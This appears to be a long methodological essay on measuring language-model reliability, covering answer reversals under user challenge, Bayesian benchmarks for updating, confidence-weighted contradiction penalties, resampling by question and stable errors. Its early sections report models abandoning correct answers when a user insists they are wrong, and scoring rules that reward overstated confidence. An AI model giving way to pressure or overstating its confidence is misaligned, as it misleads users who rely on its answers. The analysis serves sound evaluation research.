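| Llama 4 Scout | 6 of 73 (8%) | 12 of 127 (9%) | 14 of 73 (19%) | 18 of 127 (14%) |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up most of its right answers when the user said it was wrong but very few when the user asked if it was sure. GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. How an assessor ranks the two models would therefore depend on which challenge they used. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) similarly criticises existing benchmarks for fixing the content of the challenge and the number of turns without testing whether those choices affect the result.

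The benchmark's own score is less informative than these counts. A question earns 2 points if both answers are right, 1 if only one is right, and 0 if both are wrong. The total out of 400, divided by 4, gives a score from 0 to 100, which is the average of the model's accuracy before and after the challenge. Saadat and Nemzer describe the score as penalising unjustified changes and rewarding corrections, but a surrender (right, then wrong) and a correction (wrong, then right) each earn 1 point.

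Suppose two models each get 100 of the 200 first answers right. Both score 50 even if one never changes an answer and the other reverses every answer, losing all 100 right ones and correcting all 100 wrong ones.

The confidence score has a similar weakness. For each question, the model gains its stated confidence in points if its first answer is right and loses the same number if that answer is wrong. The score is the average over the 200 questions. The last column below shows what each model would have scored by stating a confidence of 100 every time.

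| Model | "Are you sure?" score | "You are wrong!" score | Confidence score | Score for always stating 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.75 | 83.75 | 69.0 | 69.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.75 | 45.00 | 39.4 | 31.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.00 | 61.75 | 42.7 | 33.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 38.00 | 37.50 | −8.9 | −27.0 |

Gemini has the highest confidence score, but its lead comes from accuracy, since it would have scored the same by always stating a confidence of 100. Llama has the lowest score, but its stated confidence improved its result the most compared with always stating 100. The scoring rule also encourages exaggeration, because a model that is 60% likely to be right maximises its expected score by stating 100.

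It seems better to report the surrender rate and the correction rate separately, because the change in overall accuracy also depends on how difficult the questions are. Let k be the surrender rate, the share of right answers that the model gives up when challenged, and c the correction rate, the share of wrong answers that it corrects. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) shows that a challenge raises accuracy only if first-turn accuracy is below c/(c + k).

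After "You are wrong!", Gemini changed 8.3% of its correct answers to wrong ones (k = 0.083) and 35.5% of its wrong answers to correct ones (c = 0.355). At these rates, the challenge lowers accuracy if it starts above a limit of 0.81 and raises it if it starts below. Gemini's first-turn accuracy was 0.845, and it had three fewer correct answers overall after the challenge. On a harder set where it started at 0.70, the same rates would have raised its accuracy by about 5 points.

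The confidence question and the challenges follow the same first answer, so an assessor can use the benchmark's published data to weight each reversal by the model's confidence in the answer it gave up. But the benchmark does not measure the model's confidence after the challenge, which is the second half of the weight.

### Two biases that pull in opposite directions

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used next-word probabilities to measure confidence before and after a challenge. Their main experiment asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second prompt then offered advice attributed to a fictitious model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or was blanked out.

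The second prompt either showed the model its first answer or replaced the answer with "xx". This let the researchers separate the effect of the advice from the effect of seeing the first answer. They asked 2,000 questions under each combination of conditions.

The first bias was a tendency to stick to a visible answer. With the advice blanked out, the model never changed an answer it could see. When the answer was hidden, the model changed it about 12% of the time, judging from the reported averages, which reflects random variation and small differences in the prompt. Seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence by about 0.21, although it had learned nothing new.

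Simple copying doesn't explain this. In a test that asked which of two numbers was even, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's right answer with the wrong one. The model changed these planted wrong answers 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own answers. The bias also disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model. This fits the earlier result in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* that presenting answers as the model's own raised its confidence in them.

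The second bias was an excessive response to disagreement. When the advice opposed its first answer, the model changed its mind 85.0% of the time if the answer was hidden and 39.2% if it was visible. To judge whether this was too much, the researchers compared the model with Bayes' rule, which gives the correct change in a probability after new evidence. For a first answer with confidence p and an opposing adviser with accuracy a, the new confidence in the first answer should be

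(1 − a)p / ((1 − a)p + a(1 − p))

For example, if the model's confidence is 0.80 and the adviser, who is right 70% of the time, disagrees, the new confidence should be 0.24/0.38 = 0.63, so the model should keep its answer. More generally, it should switch only if its confidence is below the adviser's accuracy.

Gemma switched much too easily. When its first answer was hidden, it switched more than half the time unless its confidence was above 0.77 for an adviser with 50% accuracy, 0.92 for 60% and 0.96 for 70%. The 50% result is the most striking because, on a question with two options, such advice is no better than a coin toss. On average, opposing advice moved the model's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, while supporting advice moved it only 1.1 times as far.

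These biases partly cancel out when the model can see its answer, as it can in an ordinary conversation. Its confidence after opposing advice was then on average only 0.09 above the ideal, compared with 0.30 below it when the answer was hidden. A model with a moderate reversal rate may therefore be judging the challenge well, or it may have two large faults that offset each other. Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o and o1-preview also tend to stick to a visible answer, but these are older models, and advice from a supposed colleague may not affect a model as a user's objection does.

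An assessor can also use Bayes' rule to score reversals without an answer key if the reliability of the challenge is known. *BASIL* (2025) likewise compares models' updated probabilities with the ones Bayes' rule implies. In the example above, the model's confidence in its first answer should fall by 0.17, from 0.80 to 0.63. If it fell by 0.50 instead, to 0.30, the assessor would penalise the excess of 0.33. This works in experiments that state the challenger's accuracy, but real users seldom say how often they are right.

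### Penalising early reversals more

Users can challenge an answer more than once, and it may matter when the model gives way. A user who gets a wrong answer after the first challenge may leave the conversation before the model recovers. Li, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Firm or Fickle?*, therefore give early answers more weight. Their position-weighted consistency score is

f = s₀ + s₁γ + s₂γ² + s₃γ³ + …

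where sᵢ is 1 if the model gives the right answer after challenge i and 0 if it does not, s₀ is the first answer, and γ is a discount between 0 and 0.5. The table shows the score for several patterns with three challenges and γ = 0.4.

| First answer, then after each challenge | Share right after challenges | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Right, right, right, right | 100% | 1.62 |
| Right, right, right, wrong | 67% | 1.56 |
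| Right, right, wrong, wrong | 33% | 1.40 |
| Right, wrong, right, right | 67% | 1.22 |
| Right, wrong, wrong, wrong | 0% | 1.00 |

The score separates an early lapse from a late one, which simple accuracy can't do, but it may penalise early lapses too heavily. When γ is below 0.5, each challenge counts for more than all the later ones combined. A model that gives way at the second challenge and never recovers therefore scores higher than one that wavers only at the first, however long the conversation continues.

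Li and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on multiple-choice questions with eight kinds of challenge, including an appeal to expertise and an insult. They focused on questions that a model had first answered correctly, so the score measures whether models abandon correct answers but not whether they correct wrong ones. GPT-4o had the highest average consistency score, at 1.69, and Gemini 1.5 Flash the lowest, at 1.25. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest initial accuracy, at 85%, but ranked fourth in consistency, at 1.51.

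No pattern can score more than 1/(1 − γ), so a value such as 1.69 is hard to interpret without γ. Dividing by the highest possible score puts the results on a scale from 0 to 1. It also seems better to base the weights on how people use the product. If 30% of users challenge an answer at least once and 10% do so at least twice, the first challenge should count three times as much as the second.

### When nobody knows the right answer

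All scores that separate surrender from correction require an answer key. Without one, the assessor sees only that the model changed its answer. In the Certainty Robustness Benchmark, "You are wrong!" led Gemini to switch between a right and a wrong answer 25 times, and Llama 32 times. The lower count makes Gemini look slightly more reliable, but it had more right answers to lose, and 56% of its changes were surrenders, compared with 44% of Llama's.

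An assessor can measure these proportions on labelled questions, but they may differ on unlabelled ones. If only half of Gemini's first answers had been right, just 19% of its changes would have been surrenders at the same surrender and correction rates. The labelled questions should therefore be about as difficult as those the model will get in use.

Another option is a neutral control, which shows how many reversals the challenge itself caused. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) replays the same first answer twice, once followed by a challenge and a request for the final answer, and once by the request alone. If a model changes 75 of 300 answers after the challenge and 12 after the neutral request, the challenge accounts for a net increase of 63 changes, or 21 percentage points.

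The first answer should be visible in both versions, because hiding it removes the model's tendency to stick to what it said. In the latitude experiment, a hidden-answer control would have given a background rate of about 12%, whereas the rate with the answer visible was zero. Asking again with the answer hidden is still useful for separately measuring how unstable the model's answers are.

A neutral control doesn't show whether the additional changes were improvements, since a question such as "Are you sure?" may prompt a model to rework a problem and find a mistake. How often this happens probably depends on the type of question. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that challenges with no content led models to abandon right answers, but that neither these challenges nor repeated questions led them to correct wrong ones. The models in the Certainty Robustness Benchmark corrected between 9% and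 35% of their errors, perhaps because a model can redo a calculation more easily than it can recover a missing fact. On simple factual questions, most reversals after an empty challenge may therefore replace a right answer with a wrong one or one wrong answer with another, and both deserve a penalty. On mathematics questions, the assessor needs labels showing which answers are correct to distinguish corrections from these failures.

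Tests should also let the model reply in full. *Room to Reconsider* found that correction rates were 6 to 31 percentage points higher when models could give full replies than when the researchers cut the replies short, while surrender rates changed far less. A test that allows only a one-word second answer will therefore make models look worse at correcting themselves than they are.

The assessor should include some challenges that contain evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) uses two measures: how often a model abandons a right answer when the user offers no new information, and how often it corrects a wrong answer when the user supplies relevant evidence. Reporting both rates shows whether a model that rarely abandons right answers can still accept a valid correction.

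## Building the penalty into a reliability assessment

After counting contradictions and measuring confidence, the assessor has to decide how much more a confident contradiction should count than a hedged one. Suppose models X and Y each produce 1,000 pairs of answers. X has 30 confident contradictions and 10 hedged ones, and Y has 10 confident and 70 hedged. If a hedged contradiction has a weight of 1 and a confident one has a weight of w, the penalties are 30w + 10 for X and 10w + 70 for Y.

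| Weight w | Penalty for X | Penalty for Y | Worse model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 80 | Y |
| 2 | 70 | 90 | Y |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | Tie |
| 4 | 130 | 110 | X |
| 9 | 280 | 160 | X |

The break-even weight is the difference in hedged contradictions divided by the difference in confident ones, or 60/20 = 3. If all reasonable weights are on the same side of it, the choice among them doesn't affect the ranking. If one model has more contradictions of both kinds, it is worse at any weight.

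### Testing a wide range of weights

Developers of composite scores often check whether their rankings stay the same when the weights change, but the result depends on how much they change the weights. An assessor who compared X and Y using only weights of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 would find Y worse every time and might wrongly conclude that the weight doesn't affect the ranking.

*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) shows how much the range of weights tested can matter. It ranked 37 language models by how well they imitated survey respondents, using a five-component score. Equal weights gave almost the same ranking as the original weights, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Keeping only two components lowered the correlation to 0.50.

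The check can also show which parts of a ranking are reliable. In *StoreBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that run online shops, doubling the weight for reliability from 0.2 to 0.4 moved GPT-5.6 Sol above Gemini 3.8 Flash but left the other five models in the same order. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) found that the same four models ranked highest under every composite rule tested, but the order of the top three depended on the weights.

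### Taking the weight from the cost of a wrong answer

A more principled way to choose w is to start from the cost of acting on a wrong answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, proposes a rule of this kind for scoring single answers. The instructions tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). A model with confidence p therefore expects to score

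p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. An error costs 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. (The paper prints 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

The threshold should reflect how people use the answers. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of a lift. In the earlier insurance example, a program sends answers below 0.80 to a clerk. That threshold makes sense if a wrong automatic decision costs four times as much as a right one saves, since 0.80/0.20 = 4.

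Applying the rule to contradictions requires further assumptions. Suppose that readers act on every confident statement and never on a hedged one. Compared with a right answer, a hedged statement costs its reader 1 point, because the reader gains nothing from it. A confident wrong statement costs 1 + t/(1 − t), or 1/(1 − t). If a share q of the statements in confident contradictions are true, the weight is the average cost of a confident statement divided by the cost of a hedged one:

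w = (1 − q)/(1 − t)

| Threshold t | Charge for an error, t/(1 − t) | w if half the statements are true | w if a quarter are true | w if none are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |

An assessor who uses t/(1 − t) as the weight is therefore assuming that q equals 1 − t. If t is 0.75, for example, the assumption is that a quarter of the statements are true. At most half the statements in contradictory pairs can be true, so under these assumptions X is worse whenever t is above 0.83, and Y is worse whenever t is below 0.67. Between those limits, which is worse depends on q.

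An experiment by Kalai and colleagues gives a rough estimate of q. They had four models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, answer each of 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice and then judge whether the two answers agreed. If the answers agreed, the system returned the first one, and otherwise it abstained. The published scores imply that about a fifth to a third of the withheld answers would have been right. At t = 0.75, this gives a weight of about 2.6 to 3.2. That range includes 3, so it doesn't settle the comparison of X and Y. The experiment also didn't separate confident conflicts from hedged ones.

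The assumption about readers is harder to defend. In the medical experiment described earlier, first-person hedges reduced agreement only slightly, which suggests a weight w not far above 1. But people relied far less on answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" than on those that began "I'm sure it's", which suggests a much larger w. Software that sends every hedged answer to a clerk can satisfy the assumption exactly. If the software discards the hedges, w should be 1.

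Pairs with one flat and one hedged statement are also a problem, because someone who reads the flat statement will still act on it. At t = 0.75, with half of the statements true, such a pair loses 3 points, compared with 4 for two flat statements and 2 for two hedged ones. If many of Y's 70 hedged contradictions are mixed pairs, a weight based on fully hedged pairs penalises Y too little.

### What other scoring rules imply

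Rules that penalise confident errors more than hedged ones also imply a weight. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) describes two such rules for scoring a model's judgments of claims. Under the linear rule, a wrong judgment loses points equal to the probability the model assigned to it. Under the logarithmic rule, the score is the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct label.

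On a true-or-false question, the linear rule penalises an error at 0.95 confidence 0.95/0.60 = 1.6 times as much as an error at 0.60, and the logarithmic rule penalises it ln 0.05/ln 0.40 = 3.3 times as much. With these ratios as weights, Y is worse under the linear rule and X is worse under the logarithmic rule. The linear rule also encourages exaggerated confidence, for the same reason that the confidence score in the Certainty Robustness Benchmark does.

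Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, proposes a score that also takes account of how often a model would abstain. It is

(c − l × e) × (1 − a)

where c is the probability the model gives to the right answer, e the total for wrong answers, a the probability of "I don't know", and l the charge for errors. In his example, two models both give the right answer 40%. One gives 59% to wrong answers and 1% to abstaining, while the other gives 21% to wrong answers and 39% to abstaining. With l = 1, they score −0.19 and 0.12.

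If we sampled answers from these two distributions, about 65% of the first model's pairs would conflict, compared with 19% of the second model's. The score therefore favours a model that admits ignorance over one that gives conflicting answers, even though both are right equally often. Calculating the score requires the probability of every option, including "I don't know", which many commercial models don't provide. Burns also recommends l = 3 for a threshold of 0.75, but his formal definition doesn't allow l to exceed 1 when a right answer has a weight of 1.

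### The case for an unweighted count

A weighted penalty requires a confidence measure, a cut-off and a weight, and the assessor could get any of them wrong. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested 15 small models and found that conclusions about reliability could change with details such as how researchers normalised next-word probabilities and whether software could read a model's stated confidence. An unweighted count avoids these problems because it ignores confidence, giving 40 for X and 80 for Y.

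The weighted comparison is much more sensitive to labelling errors. Suppose that a judge misread 10 of Y's confident contradictions as hedged. Y would then have 20 confident and 60 hedged contradictions, and the break-even weight would rise from 3 to 5. These 10 errors would reverse the verdict of an assessor using a weight of 4.

The argument against the unweighted count is that setting w to 1 is also a choice. It ignores that X has three times as many confident contradictions, and it loses the link with calibration, which was the strongest reason to treat confident and hedged contradictions differently. It seems best to publish the unweighted total together with the confident and hedged counts, so that readers who prefer a different weight can apply it.

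### Comparing models of different accuracy

A model that is always right never contradicts itself, and neither does one that always gives the same wrong answer. Models with middling accuracy can contradict themselves the most. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and Marasović, 2023) therefore compares a model's consistency with what is possible at its accuracy.

They use pairs of closely related questions, such as which of two plant genera has more species and which has fewer. A pair counts as consistent only if the model answers both questions correctly. Suppose a model gets a answers right over n pairs, including both answers in c of the pairs. If every way of spreading the a right answers over the 2n questions is equally likely, the probability of exactly c fully correct pairs is

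C(n, c) × C(n − c, a − 2c) × 2^(a − 2c) / C(2n, a)

where C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c items from n. Relative consistency is the sum of these probabilities for all values up to the model's own c. For example, there are six ways to place two right answers among two pairs of questions, and two of them put both right answers in the same pair. A model that gets one pair fully right has a relative consistency of 100%. A model that gets one answer right in each pair has 4/6, or 67%.

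This measure gives credit for correct pairs rather than for the absence of contradictions, but the two are closely related when each question has two possible answers. If a model names the same plant as having both more and fewer species, exactly one of its answers is right. The number of contradictions is therefore a − 2c. The table applies this formula to the researchers' example of two models tested on 100 pairs.

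| | Less accurate model | More accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 200 | 130 | 150 |
| Pairs with both answers right | 45 | 55 |
| Contradictions | 40 | 40 |
| Contradictions expected by chance | 45.7 | 37.7 |
| Relative consistency | 93.0% | 37.1% |

Both models contradict themselves 40 times, which is fewer than expected by chance for the less accurate model and slightly more than expected for the more accurate one. Johnson and Marasović still consider the more accurate model the better choice for practical use. Relative consistency is more useful for comparing training methods, since it shows which method makes a model more consistent than its accuracy alone would predict.

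The relative consistency calculation assumes that all questions are equally difficult, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic. A model is likely to get both questions right in an easy pair and both wrong in a hard one, so it will usually look more consistent than chance. The score also approaches 0% or 100% as the number of pairs grows. In one reading test with 844 pairs, three training methods all scored 100.0%, although their accuracy ranged from 65.7% to 76.6%. Reporting the number of contradictions expected by chance beside the actual number is simpler and shows the size of the difference.

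### One blended score or a separate line

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide reliability into four dimensions: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, as agents on tasks such as web research and customer service. Each agent attempted each task five times. If it succeeded in a share p of the attempts, its outcome consistency on that task was (2p − 1)². The researchers averaged this over all tasks.

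An agent scores 1 on a task if it succeeds every time or fails every time, 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times out of five. The score is based only on whether each attempt succeeds, so an agent that fails in five different ways still counts as consistent. It also depends on the number of attempts. An agent with an even chance of success should score 0, but random variation raises its expected score to 0.20 with five attempts.

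The framework measures confidence separately, using the Brier score, and does not use it to weight inconsistency. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also lists consistency and predictability as separate dimensions. *GardenBench* (2026) checks whether a model gives the same answer to a prompt on different days, and *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) focuses on success rates over repeated attempts. None of these frameworks seems to weight inconsistency by confidence, so an assessor who does has no established standard to follow and should explain the choice.

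Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into one score but leave safety out, because an average could hide rare catastrophic failures. An average could also hide confident contradictions. If an overall score gives equal weight to accuracy, calibration, robustness and the share of pairs without a contradiction, then doubling the contradiction rate from 4% to 8% lowers the score by only one percentage point. Raising accuracy by four percentage points would offset that drop.

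*Beyond Hallucinations* (2025) illustrates the risk. Its composite score is a weighted average of calibration, robustness and a measure of uncertainty. The paper describes models that score at least 0.8 as suitable for use with minimal supervision. A model with perfect calibration and robustness but only 0.4 for uncertainty would reach that threshold with equal weights (0.80) and with both alternative sets of weights in the paper (0.85 and 0.82).

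Blending the contradiction penalty into an overall score can also penalise the same mistake more than once. Every confident contradiction contains a false statement, which may already have lowered the model's accuracy and calibration scores. This is less of a problem if the report lists contradictions on a separate line, since nobody adds the lines together.

Buyers often have to choose one model, which is the main argument for a blended score, but they can also choose by setting a limit for each line, as Rabanser and colleagues suggest for consistency and safety. If the limit for confident contradictions is 2% of pairs, X fails with 3% and Y passes with 1%, provided the counts are precise enough to tell them apart.

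### Resampling by question

Ten answers to one question make 45 pairs, but these pairs are not independent. If nine answers are "Japan" and one is "Hong Kong", that one answer produces nine contradictions. X's 30 confident contradictions could all come from two questions, one where its answers split 7 to 3 (21 contradictions) and one where they split 9 to 1 (9 contradictions).

Treating pairs of answers to the same question as independent makes the contradiction rate look far too precise. Suppose a model gives ten answers to each of 200 questions, and its answers split 9 to 1 on 20 of the questions and agree on the rest. That gives 180 contradictory pairs out of 9,000, a rate of 2%. The usual formula for independent pairs gives a margin of error of about ±0.3 percentage points, but the correct margin is about ±0.8.

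The assessor can get the right margin of error by resampling whole questions, a method known as the cluster bootstrap. A program draws 200 questions at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and keeps all the answers to each. It recalculates the score, repeats this several thousand times, and reports the range of the middle 95% of scores. When comparing two models, the program should use the same drawn questions for both, because some questions are hard for every model. If the questions come from a few topics and users will ask about others, it should resample whole topics instead.

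The same 2,000 answers could instead cover 1,000 questions with two answers each. This would give only 1,000 pairs, but each would come from a different question, and the margin would be about ±0.9 points, almost the same as for the 9,000 pairs. Covering more questions also makes the test more representative.

More answers per question still help find rare failures. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that models with similar safety scores after a few repetitions of each prompt had different failure rates when researchers repeated the prompts more often, which changed the ranking. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) repeats each prompt about 100 times to study the whole distribution of responses. Because the number of answers per question can change a ranking, a report has to state it.

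Repeating the scoring is also worthwhile. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), which measures whether a model's judgments agree with its own outputs, ran 200 cases five times each. On average, 92.3% of the runs gave the case's most common result. Averages for individual models ranged from 82.5% for Mistral Large to 96.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, but each came from only about 15 cases, too few to rank the models.

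### A one-page report

The following example reports results for X and Y, with invented details. The 1,000 pairs come from 100 yes-or-no questions with five answers each. X contradicted itself on eight questions and Y on 16 others. For each model, the answers split 3 to 2 on half of these questions (six conflicting pairs each) and 4 to 1 on the other half (four each). Brackets show approximate 95% intervals from resampling by question.

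| Result | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88% | 89% |
| Questions answered wrongly every time | 8 | 3 |
| All contradictions | 40 (16 to 70) | 80 (46 to 120) |
| Confident contradictions | 30 (8 to 56) | 10 (0 to 26) |
| Hedged contradictions | 10 (0 to 26) | 70 (38 to 108) |
| Contradictions expected by chance at this accuracy | 212 | 196 |
| Penalty at w = 1, 3 and 9 | 40, 100, 280 | 80, 100, 160 |

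The test does not establish which model is more reliable. Y had 40 more contradictions in total (interval about −8 to 88), while X had 20 more confident contradictions (interval about −7 to 49). No weight of 1 or more separates the models clearly. If the rates stayed the same, a test with about 400 questions would have an 80% chance of confirming the difference in confident contradictions.

If the assessor had treated all 1,000 pairs as independent, the same counts would have shown a clear difference for any weight below about 1.7 or above about 8, and the assessor might have declared a winner on the basis of a few questions.

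The report should also disclose how the assessor obtained the figures:

| What to disclose | Entry in this example |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Customers ask about their insurance cover and read the answers without a displayed probability |
| Models and settings | Exact versions, the temperature customers get, no web search, no memory between sessions |
| Dates | All answers collected within one week |
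| Questions | 100 questions, each with one right answer and a stated date and scope, chosen before collecting answers |
| Repeated answers | Five per question, each to a different wording that a person had checked, in fresh sessions |
| Instructions | No request for hedges and no mention of a penalty for errors |
| Definition | Two answers that favour opposite sides; pairs of "possibly" answers excluded |
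| Detection | Two people labelled every answer as yes, no or neither, so no detector correction was necessary |
| Confidence measure | Decisiveness, scored by a named LLM judge that the assessor had compared with human ratings |
| Cut-off | Both answers at 0.80 or above |
| Other cut-offs | Confident contradictions at 0.70: X 34, Y 14; at 0.90: X 24, Y 6 |
| Weight | 1 for hedged and 3 for confident, from t = 0.75 and q = 0.25, fixed before seeing the results |
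| Break-even weight | 3.0 at cut-offs of 0.70 and 0.80, and 3.2 at 0.90 |
| Uncertainty | 10,000 resamples of whole questions, using the same questions for both models |
| Data | Questions, answers, labels and confidence scores available for others to recalculate the results |

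## Errors the score misses and behaviour it rewards

A model that repeats the same wrong answer every time has a contradiction score of zero, however carefully the assessor collects and checks its answers. The score also becomes less informative once developers use it to train or choose models, because a model can lower its penalty without becoming more reliable.

### The same wrong answer every time

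Semantic entropy can't detect these stable errors either. *Semantic Energy* (2025) describes a question to which a model gave five wrong answers with the same meaning, so the entropy was 0. Many errors in the September 2026 study of self-reported confidence were also unanimous.

Using a larger model may not help. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that these errors were as frequent or more frequent in larger models. Four types of error detector, including some that don't compare answers, had clear difficulty detecting them.

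An assessor with an answer key can separate stable errors from scattered ones. Li, He and colleagues use two measures for this in *From Sampling to Cognition* (2026). Sampling accuracy is the share of repeated answers that are right. Error semantic entropy is the semantic entropy of the wrong answers alone, divided by the logarithm of the number of samples so that it ranges from 0 to 1. The table applies both measures to invented sets of ten answers to the question "Which place had the highest life expectancy in 2023?" The right answer is Hong Kong.

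| Ten answers | Conflicting pairs, out of 45 | Sampling accuracy | Error entropy | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan ten times | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Ten different wrong places | 45 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hong Kong once, Japan nine times | 9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Hong Kong seven times, Japan three times | 21 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Hong Kong seven times, three different wrong places | 24 | 0.7 | 0.48 | 0.74 |

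A contradiction score would penalise the second model heavily and the first not at all, although both are always wrong.

The last column is the researchers' combined score, CogConf, intended to estimate the model's internal confidence. If no answer is right, the score is 0.25 × (1 − entropy), reduced further if the model sometimes abstains. Otherwise it is the accuracy a plus 0.25 × (1 − a) × entropy, with abstentions counted as another kind of error. Oddly, replacing one of the ten wrong answers in the table with a right one lowers the score from 0.25 to 0.10. It seems better to report accuracy and entropy separately.

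### Errors that follow from earlier errors

A long answer can contain several false statements that agree with each other. For example, a model that names the wrong university for a scientist may then invent a supervisor who worked there. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, tested whether semantic entropy can detect these later errors. Chakrabarti had Qwen3 models write long factual answers and checked each claim with a web search. The table compares the average entropy of the first unsupported claim in a series with that of the unsupported claims immediately after it.

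| Model | First unsupported claim | Unsupported claims that follow | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 | 28% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.306 | 0.203 | 33% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.255 | 0.167 | 34% |

There were 10,900 following claims and only 2,858 first ones, so the signal was weaker for most of the errors, but it did not disappear. The comparison covers only unsupported claims. To know how many of the later errors a detector would catch, we would also need the entropy of true claims at similar points in the answers.

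The likely cause is that the model continues from whatever is already in the text, including its own mistakes. After a first unsupported claim, the model's uncertainty about the next word fell by half almost immediately, while its disagreement with a larger model took three to five words or word pieces to halve.

Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models are less reliable, but the figures don't support this in general. On one set of questions, the share of Qwen3-0.6B's claims that were unsupported rose from 63.0% at the start of an answer to about 72% at the end, a relative increase of 13.9%. For Qwen3-32B, the share rose from 11.1% to about 28%, a relative increase of 152.8%. The larger model's accuracy declined more during an answer, but it was still much more accurate at the end.

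An assessor should regenerate whole answers in fresh sessions to find such errors. Mündler and colleagues regenerated single sentences from the text before them, which leaves any earlier false claims in the prompt. Their method probably misses some contradictions that a new answer would reveal.

### Comparing answers from different models

Other models can sometimes expose a stable error when there is no answer key. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, developed a score for this at MIT and partner institutions. It has two parts. The first is the model's disagreement with itself, calculated as 1 minus the average similarity between its own answers. The second is its average disagreement with other models, minus its disagreement with itself. The combined score, which they call total uncertainty,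 is the sum:

self-disagreement + (cross-model disagreement − self-disagreement) = cross-model disagreement

Self-disagreement cancels out, so the total measures only how much the model's answers differ from those of other models. Inconsistency still raises the total indirectly, because a model that keeps changing its answer can't always match the others. The table shows invented cases in which the right answer is again Hong Kong. Matching answers have a similarity of 1, and different answers have a similarity of 0.

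| Model being tested | Four other models | Self-disagreement | Second part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Japan | Two always Japan, two always Hong Kong | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Half Japan, half Hong Kong | All always Japan | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always Hong Kong | All always Japan | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always Japan | All always Japan | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score detects the stable error in the first row. In the third row, it gives the worst possible result to the only model that is right.

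Hamidieh and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks: seven sets of questions, one set of arithmetic problems, German-to-English translation, and summarisation. They used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer. According to MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, simply choosing models from different developers worked better than the more complex approaches they tried. To keep the comparison fair, they used ten answers for both methods, either all from the model being tested or two from each of the five models.

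Across all tasks and models, the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers rose from 0.707 with self-disagreement to 0.746 with the combined score. The next table shows five-model averages for some of the tasks.

| Task | Self-disagreement | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several facts) | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Translation | 0.74 | 0.87 |
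| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Arithmetic | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.53 | 0.56 |

Two of the three largest gains, those on CoQA and translation, are less certain than they look. Each task had 100 prompts, and the models were right on more than 90% of them for these two tasks, so each AUROC depends on between three and nine errors. The HotpotQA result is better supported because each model made at least 29 errors.

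The combined score also did worse than self-disagreement in at least eight of the 50 combinations of model and task. Five were for Llama 3.1 8B, whose AUROC on arithmetic fell from 0.727 to 0.626. It was the most accurate of the five models on that task, so the other models' mistakes may have made its right answers look doubtful. But this won't always happen to a stronger model. In a separate test on TriviaQA, the combined score still did better than self-disagreement for a 32-billion-parameter model whose answers were compared with those of smaller models.

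The method works best on questions with only one right answer, which are also the best suited to counting contradictions. Counting confirmed contradictions between models, instead of comparing numerical representations of meaning, would avoid the problem noted earlier of rating opposite statements as similar.

The score still misses errors that all the models share, as in the last row of the invented cases. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that similar training data or biases can make models agree on a falsehood. TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, had one of the smallest gains. The researchers attribute this to questions with several valid answers, but shared misconceptions would have the same effect.

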